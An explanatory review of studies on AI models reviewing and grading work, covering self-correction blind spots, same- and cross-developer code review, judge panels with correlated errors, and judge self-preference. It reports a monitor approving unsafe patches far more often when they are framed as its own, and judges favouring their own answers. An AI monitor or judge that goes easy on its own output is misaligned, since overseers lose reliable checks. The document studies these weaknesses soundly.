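Recent models from the same developer still differ in how many errors they fix and introduce during review. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell when errors in a simulation undermine a recommendation based on it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net improvement of only two.

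For code, this research is mainly a warning against letting a reviewer freely rewrite what it reviews. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites studies in which programs that had passed their tests broke after a model revised its own code without running it, or after a reviewing agent edited the code. A reviewer that only comments can't break code directly, because a person or agent still has to act on the comments. OpenAI and Anthropic both make fixing a separate step by default, but this gives little protection if the agent making the fixes accepts every comment.

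### Reviewing in a fresh context

Self-correction tests usually ask a model to reconsider something it has just said. A fresh-context review starts a new session without the conversation in which the model did the work. This might help because that conversation contains the reasoning that led to a mistake, and because a model may treat text differently when it appears as its own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the second possibility by putting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Fourteen open models, none of them trained to reason at length, often corrected the error in the user's message but left the identical one in their own. Tsui calls this a blind spot and measures it at 64.5% on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct these errors but usually didn't. Tsui traces the problem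 to training examples that seldom show a model correcting itself. Newer reasoning models may therefore have a smaller blind spot.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when newer models rate code. GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by the probability that a working patch was rated higher than a failing one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

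GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it rated a patch in the same response in which it wrote it. Ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. In another of the study's tests, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation rather than from being told who wrote the patch.

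Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. A fresh context therefore let GPT-5 judge its own patches about as well as a model from another developer did. However, both scores are so close to perfect that a difference between the two models would be hard to see, and the failing patches may have been easy to spot. Testing a reviewer only on other models' code could also mislead a developer, since the bias largely disappeared there. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not test the long sessions in which coding agents usually work.

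The evidence is weaker for full reviews, in which the model has to find the errors and not just give a rating. In an experiment in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The table gives precision, recall and F1 (their harmonic mean), averaged over the reviews.

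| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished work only, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The original request and the finished work, in a new session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The original conversation and an earlier review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, but its small lead over a first review there could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over both. Song later excluded one run because its records could not be confirmed as the model's own output, and withdrew the broader claim. Another weakness of the comparison is that the model wrote its reviews in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the old ones.

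According to Song's automatic matching, every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The precision figures are probably too low, because comments about real but unplanted errors counted as false alarms. Even so, changing the context helped much less than one might hope. A new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the reviewer still has whatever falsehoods the author model learned in training.

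Developers can run Anthropic's local review command before opening a pull request. The command used to run inside the main conversation, but Anthropic says it now runs in its own context window by default so that the review doesn't fill up the conversation.

### How common same-product review is

When an AI tool reviews an AI agent's pull request on GitHub, it is usually the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public activity from January 2024 to April 2026 and found 248,641 pull requests that an identifiable AI agent had written and an AI tool had reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. The number of AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. Only 8.8% of the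 agent-written pull requests in the data had any AI review that the researchers could detect.

The share of pull requests reviewed by the same agent that wrote them depends heavily on the agent. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot pull requests in the sample, and Codex reviewed 54.1% of its own. For Claude Code the figure was 0.5%, although the data covers only public repositories and Anthropic's managed reviewer is for business customers. Copilot's share is so high partly because it is widely used as a reviewer. It now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, which could mean that the code was fine or that it missed something.

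Of the four products that reviewed enough pull requests from both their own product and others, three left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products. Codex was the exception, with about 0.9 on each. Most of the gap came from a small number of pull requests with very many comments, and the two groups differed in size, programming language and project, so the averages don't establish that models are stricter with their own code, or even that they aren't more lenient with it.

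Selvanayagam and Ghaleb can't say which kind of review is better. They had no list of the real bugs in these pull requests, so they could not calculate recall, and they did not check whether the comments were right. Their categories also separate products rather than models, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of using a different model.

Even a better reviewer would not satisfy everyone who has to accept the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about pull requests written by AI. Respondents did not reject such work outright, but they wanted a clear rationale, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would take responsibility for the code after the merge. A second model can help with the testing but can't take that responsibility.

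## Review by a model from another developer

If a model tends to overlook its own mistakes, another developer's model might catch them. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, both offer products built on this idea, and both have published benchmark results that support it. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the reviewer being a different model from the author.

### GitHub's Rubber Duck

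GitHub released Rubber Duck, the reviewer that found the Open Library bug, in April 2026. Copilot's main agent normally consults it after drafting a plan, after writing complicated code, and after writing tests but before running them. The agent can also ask for a critique when its attempts keep failing, and the user can request one at any time. GitHub expects the review of the plan to help most, because a bad decision at that stage affects everything that follows. The agent usually skips the review for small, routine changes.

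The reviewer receives the plan, code or tests and can also read the rest of the project. Each time, Copilot chooses a reviewing model that contrasts with the one running the session. In May, GitHub added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions and made the newer GPT-5.5 available as a reviewer for Claude sessions. The reviewer labels each problem as blocking, non-blocking or a suggestion, and is instructed to ignore style. GitHub says the main agent summarizes the critique for the user. That agent makes the final decision, though, and can dismiss a correct criticism.

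Rubber Duck also caught a bug in NodeBB, a program for running online forums. New code had stopped writing a database entry that three other files still read. If the change had gone live, the email confirmation page would have stopped working, with no error message. A reviewer could find this bug only by looking beyond the changed lines.

GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro and compared the pair with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Sonnet's own family, working alone. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between the two Claude models:

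(pair's score − Sonnet's score) / (Opus's score − Sonnet's score) = 0.747

GitHub doesn't give the three scores, so the size of the gain is unknown. The reviewer added about 1.5 points if Opus scored two points more than Sonnet, and about 7.5 if Opus scored ten more. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involve at least three files and normally take more than 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

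GitHub reports no test in which another Claude model reviewed Sonnet's work. If a second Sonnet session had closed half the gap, much of the gain would be due to review in general. A review by Opus would have been even more informative, since Opus is stronger than Sonnet but comes from the same family. GitHub also doesn't report how GPT-5.4 does on these problems by itself. If it solves more of them than Sonnet does, the gain may come from having a stronger model review the code.

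### Microsoft's Critique

Microsoft announced Critique in March 2026 as part of Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a company's own files to write long reports. A GPT model researches and drafts the report, and Claude reviews the draft before the user sees it. Microsoft says this review improves the report's structure and completeness, favours reputable sources, and makes sure that citations support the key statements. According to AiNews, the second model in Critique also refines the report, whereas Rubber Duck only comments.

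In the Critique mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent, GPT currently always writes the draft and Claude always reviews it. Sophia reported for Reuters that Microsoft expected to let GPT review Claude's drafts later. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* says that Researcher uses Critique by default when a company has enabled Anthropic's models. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed Critique as in development. A separate mode, Model Council, shows reports from different models side by side.

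Microsoft tested Critique on the benchmark in *DRACO*, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Most of them work at Perplexity, an AI search company, and they built the benchmark from requests to its research product. Its 100 tasks cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Experts wrote a rubric for each task with an average of about 39 criteria, roughly half of them about factual accuracy, and a model judges whether a report meets each one. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher (standard error 1.9) than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original study.

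The post also gives the lead as 13.88%, which implies that Perplexity's score was about 50.4. Zhong and colleagues scored each system with three judges, and Perplexity's system received 50.4 from GPT-5.2, 70.5 from Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft therefore probably used GPT-5.2 as the judge, so a GPT model would have graded reports that another GPT model drafted. This may not have mattered much, since GPT-5.2 ranked OpenAI's two research systems last in the original study.

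The choice of comparison system is a bigger problem. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes the result as a win over "single-model approaches", but Researcher and Perplexity's system differ in much more than the number of models, including their search tools and instructions. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Opus 4.6 scored 50.4 inside Perplexity's system and 42.7 with Anthropic's standard search and coding tools. That 7.7-point difference, with the same model, is slightly larger than Critique's lead. Zhong and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't attribute a system's performance to its separate parts.

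Every other score in Microsoft's chart comes from the original study, so the chart doesn't include Researcher with the review turned off, or a version in which GPT reviewed its own draft. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* lists gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. These gains probably come from a different comparison or use a different scale, because an overall score would not normally rise by seven points when no category rises by more than about three. If the order of the gains is right, Critique improved the coverage and presentation of the reports more than their accuracy.

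CIAOPS's *Comparing LLMs in Copilot services* (2026) informally compared Critique with a single model inside Researcher. It gave each mode the same long prompt and had two AI tools grade the reports out of ten. Critique scored 9.30, Claude alone 8.88 and the automatic setting 7.63. One prompt can't establish much. By Microsoft's description, the automatic setting should also use Critique when Anthropic's models are available. If it did here, two reports produced the same way differed by 1.67 points, about four times Critique's lead over Claude alone.

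### Song's experiment

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of using a different model as the reviewer. It reused the 30 artifacts (code, documents and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6) and their 150 planted errors from the earlier study of fresh-context review. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed every artifact three times with the original request in view and three times without it. The 360 reviews by Claude from the earlier study brought the total to 900 sessions.

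The table shows how single reviews compared when the reviewer saw only the finished work.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the outside models differed significantly from Claude in F1. Comments from Flash, the lightweight reviewer, were correct slightly more often than the others', but Flash found the fewest errors. Its F1 fell to 24.0% when it was given the original request.

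The result was clearer when Song pooled the findings of two reviews. Two reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain runs from 6.7 to 22 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.4's review alone found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews combined, so much of the gain may simply come from adding a better reviewer.

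Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where all the sessions had worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of about four percentage points that was not significant. Still, if only capability mattered, replacing one GPT-5.4 review with a Claude review should have lowered the total. The total rose slightly instead, which hints that the two models notice different things.

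The hint is weak because Claude's results varied widely. Its three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison used the round that found 56. Across the combinations that Song tried, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors. The lower end is below the 52.4% that two reviews by GPT-5.4 found.

The mixed pair also missed more errors than two independent reviewers would have. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so they would both have missed about 54 by chance. They both missed 65, an error correlation of about 0.3. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

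A model from another developer can also raise false alarms that a model from the author model's family would not. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer reported that a tool or feature connected with the author model did not exist.

The results depended on the kind of work. On documents, every outside reviewer did better than Claude in any session, with F1 scores from 30.1% to 42.1%, compared with at most 24.5% for Claude. On code, Claude in a new session did best, at 40.7%. An average over all three kinds of work is therefore of little use to someone choosing a reviewer for Claude's code. Song did not test these differences for significance, and they might change if the program matched comments to errors differently.

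### Weaknesses and attempts at replication

Song was the sole author, and the baseline is poorly documented. Song excluded one run, and the remaining records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions that lack the model's raw output, so Song treats them as unverified. A program matched comments to errors, and it could credit a comment that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. It may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean. GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's comments mention the answer key, but the model could still have seen it.

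Planted errors, like the bugs inserted to train CriticGPT, are also a poor test of shared blind spots. A model can plant an error that it would normally detect, so a fresh session of the same model may well catch it. The experiment could then underestimate the value of a reviewer from another developer.

Song checked the result on ReaLMistake, a public benchmark of errors that models made on their own. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of errors found by only 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This neither confirms nor refutes the main result, since the reviews came from early 2024 and judged only whether a whole response contained an error.

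Another small study shows how easily chance can produce an apparent gain. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, tested a review pipeline that uses models from different families, running it three times on each of eight pieces of code with planted defects. One round of review found the defect in 14 of the 24 runs, and a two-round version found it in 22. The difference looks significant (p = 0.017) if the runs are independent, but runs on the same piece of code tend to have the same outcome. When Kwon allowed for this, p rose to 0.0625, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

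In the first round, two versions of the pipeline used identical prompts, but one found 15 defects and the other found 20. Their second rounds added only three and two more, respectively. A developer who ran each version once could easily have mistaken this variation for the effect of a better design. A study of outside reviewers therefore needs repeated runs of the same-model baseline, and GitHub and Microsoft don't report any.

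### Swapping the author and the checker

In the best-controlled study, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed both their own programs and the other's. The models wrote the programs to solve 116 recent problems from programming contests. The reviewer read the problem and the program, then had to return a complete final program without running any code. Hidden tests were used to check whether the final program worked.

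| Author | Checker | Programs that passed, before and after review | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 → 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 → 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 → 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 → 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, a gain of 21 passes. GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised the rate to 84.5%, a gain of 15. The difference of six passes could be due to Claude being a different model, to it being better at these problems, or to chance. Without the self-review comparison, a study might have credited all 21 passes to using another developer's model.

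The results for Claude's programs suggest that a reviewer's capability matters more than whether it is a different model. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's ten failures, as many as Claude did, so being different gave it no visible advantage in finding Claude's mistakes. It also broke 13 working programs, and the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%.

Averaging the four results roughly separates the effect of using a different model from the effect of which model does the checking. Self-review and cross-review each include both models once as author and once as checker, so neither has the stronger models. Self-review ended with 204 passes out of 232 and cross-review with 200, a difference of 1.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. With Claude as the checker, 210 programs passed, compared with 194 with GPT-5.5, an average difference of 6.9 points across programs written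 by both models.

Claude's programs had only ten failures, though, and an outside reviewer might have done better with more to find. The reviewer also had to submit a program even if it found nothing wrong, which made it easy to break a working one. Xiang and colleagues looked at some of the broken programs and found that GPT-5.5 tended to discard a working approach and start again. A Rubber Duck reviewer could only have suggested this, so the experiment may be a better guide to Critique, where the reviewer refines the draft. The experiment also tested only one pair of models, on short programs rather than changes to a large project.

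Claude working alone cost about 23 cents per problem and passed more tests than GPT-5.5 with a Claude reviewer, which cost about 44 cents. If a developer has access to a clearly stronger model, having it write the code may be better than having it review a weaker model's code.

### Evidence that difference itself helps

The strongest evidence for difference comes from a larger study of problems with known answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. A checker judged whether each answer was right. Lu and colleagues then calculated how much a developer would gain by having the author model try again until the checker accepted an answer:

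gain = share of accepted answers that are right − author model's accuracy

Lu and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when only the answers that a checker accepts are kept. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. On average, the gain was largest when the checker came from another model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba makes both. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

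Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' answers were in wording and content. The more similar the answers were, the more often the checker accepted a wrong one. Among pairs of models from different families, the gain was also smaller when the answers were more similar. This fits the idea that a checker is more easily persuaded by reasoning like its own.

Even this study doesn't fully separate the effect of using different models from the effect of their capability. An author model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from review, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50. A strong model therefore has less room to improve the answers when it checks its own work than when it checks a weaker model from another family, and its remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Strong models may also give similar answers because they are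 right more often, so similarity could partly reflect the author model's accuracy.

Some models may gain little from reviewing their answers because they already check them while writing. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Xiang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Claude, which took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write each program and gained nothing from reviewing its own work.

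Checkers also helped more with maths and logic than with questions that depended on specialized knowledge. A model can verify a completed Sudoku without being able to solve the puzzle, but it can usually check an obscure fact only if it learned that fact in training. An outside model helps with such a fact only if its training covered something that the author model's did not.

On present evidence, the reviewer's capability explains the gains from a single review better than its difference from the author model does. The case for difference is stronger when a developer pools the findings of two reviewers, because even the weaker one can catch errors that the other missed. A developer who runs only one review should probably choose whichever model reviews that kind of work best, and prefer another family when two candidates are about equally good. None of these studies compared two equally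 accurate checkers, one from the author model's family and one from outside it, on mistakes that the author model had made by itself.

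## Panels of models as graders

When two models review the same code, a developer can combine their lists of bugs. Grades are harder to combine because each answer needs a single score and the models may give different ones. Developers often have a panel of models vote on the score. The more often the panel's members make the same mistake, the less the panel adds.

### From one judge to a panel

Researchers usually call a checker that grades answers a "judge". *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to use one. The judge can score an answer without a reference, compare it with a reference answer, or choose the better of two answers. Benchmarks use all three methods. Choices between two answers also serve as preference data, the labelled comparisons that developers use to train reward models.

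Public leaderboards and internal evaluations often use a single judge, according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026). But the choice of judge can change the result. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that response length biased three of the four judges it compared. A panel should reduce the effect of such biases if its members don't all share them.

Verga and colleagues at Cohere tested a panel of three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared the panel with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether a model's answer matched a reference answer. The table shows how well each judge agreed with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

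| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much to run. But on Natural Questions each member also beat GPT-4 on its own, so most of the improvement there came from replacing GPT-4, not from pooling. The panel led its best member by 0.014 on that set and by 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than Haiku. GPT-4's low score was also partly due to its instructions. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

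Pooling helped more on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from people's votes, compared with 0.883 for the best single judges and 0.817 for GPT-4. No single judge was best on every test, so a panel also helps a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

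The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, k, choose between two options, one of which is right. Each voter picks the right one with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(k, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

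where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of k. If p is more than one half, P rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. Voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% as a group of three and 90.1% as a group of nine. If p is less than one half, adding voters makes the group worse.

The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If nine judges always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. Even judges with good average accuracy can fail as a panel on a question where a common misconception misleads most models. On such a question, p is below one half, and adding more such models makes a wrong majority more likely.

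### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance v·(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average of m independent errors has variance v/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

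m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In practice, φ is the mean error correlation over all pairs of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured it at 0.391 for a panel of nine models. The panel therefore has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes m approaches 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
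|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The first five judges supply about 90% of the effective votes that all nine do. Making the judges less alike would help more than adding judges, since halving φ to about 0.2 would raise the nine-judge panel to 3.5 effective votes. The formula describes how much averaging reduces error but doesn't by itself predict the majority's accuracy, so Kohli also measured that.

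### The nine-judge study

Kohli, at Apple, assembled the panel from nine models in seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

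To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli recorded how often each judge mistook each label for another on items of low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated each judge's vote at random according to those rates and took the majority on each item. The simulated judges were as accurate as the real ones, but their errors were independent of each other among items with the same correct label and level of human disagreement.

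| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction and never clearly beat its best member. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct labels to know which judge was best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a developer without those labels could easily have picked the wrong one.

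All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. Someone who trusted every unanimous label would therefore have accepted 29 wrong ones. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong. Unanimous labels were still much more reliable than majority labels on items where the judges disagreed, which were correct 63.1% of the time.

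Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce correlated errors. The error correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Removing Gemini from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals raised it at least slightly.

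Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Labelling a pair of sentences is closer to answering a question than to grading another model's work, so Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses and the right choice is known. The panel had 1.99 effective votes there and was right 92.7% of the time, below the 95.5% of its best member and the 99.5% predicted for independent votes. Kohli did not test code review or grading long answers, where errors might be less correlated.

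### Why weighting the votes hardly helped

Majority voting counts all judges equally, though some are better than others, so Kohli tried giving them different weights. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy on other items. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without an answer key. At best, these methods closed about 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes.

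Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI by only 0.2 points. On 51 items, no judge gave the correct label, so no weighting could have produced it. On the other items the panel got wrong, the weights would have had to favour the minority, but the judges' accuracies ranged only from about 64% to 72%, so weighting by accuracy changed few results. Dawid–Skene treats agreement among judges as a sign of accuracy, but judges that share errors also agree with each other. On MNLI, the method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

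A third method used the correlations to give less weight to judges that duplicated others. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considered it too unstable to rely on.

### Ambiguous items and newer judges

People often disagree about language inference, and the most common human label isn't always the only reasonable one. If all nine judges chose another defensible label, the study would count nine shared errors. To test how much this mattered, Kohli looked at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on these, more than on the full set but still far from nine. Ambiguity therefore explains only a small part of the low effective vote count.

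Disagreement among people about the right label may explain many of the items that every judge got wrong. Of those 51 items, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and only five came from the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's label. The 9.1% error rate on unanimous verdicts would probably be lower on questions with clear answers.

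The result also holds for newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer than Kohli's nine judges on all three. By the formula above, the mean error correlation on MNLI was about 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's panel. The correlation may be higher because the newer models are more alike, or because the panel included several versions of the same product, such as four Qwen models.

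Li and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each item has one right label. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel should split its votes roughly the same way. They measured the squared difference between the panel's split and the human one, then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would come as close on average. The 32 judges were equivalent to about 2.3 human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

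Choosing the members more carefully did help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, they looked for the one with the most varied errors. On the three inference datasets and a fourth about toxic comments, the best replacements increased the effective panel size, which measures how varied the errors are, by 25% to 56%. The majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, even though the new members ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy and the ones they replaced ranked first to sixth.

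This is direct evidence that a weaker judge can improve a panel by being different from the other judges. But the gain in accuracy was small, and it might shrink on new items because the researchers chose and evaluated the panels on the same ones. A developer would also need labelled items to find the right replacements.

### Self-preference

Judges may also share a bias about whose answers are good. The best-known example is self-preference, in which a judge rates its own answers too highly. Self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge that picks its own answer 90% of the time may have written the better answer that often.

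In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. Earlier studies had counted every vote for such an answer as self-preference. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, and would then often choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured the difference:

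self-preference = probability of choosing its own bad answer − probability of choosing another model's bad answer

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured the earlier way remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference tended to be larger in larger models. On a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning on average, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the models in the study were from 2024 or earlier.

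*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with ten judges, including the newer Kimi K2.6. Kimi had the largest raw gap between its ratings of its own work and of others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work highly. After accounting for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on average, although the judges varied considerably.

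A test on medical questions did find it in current models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

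If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 1. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because its answer is good.

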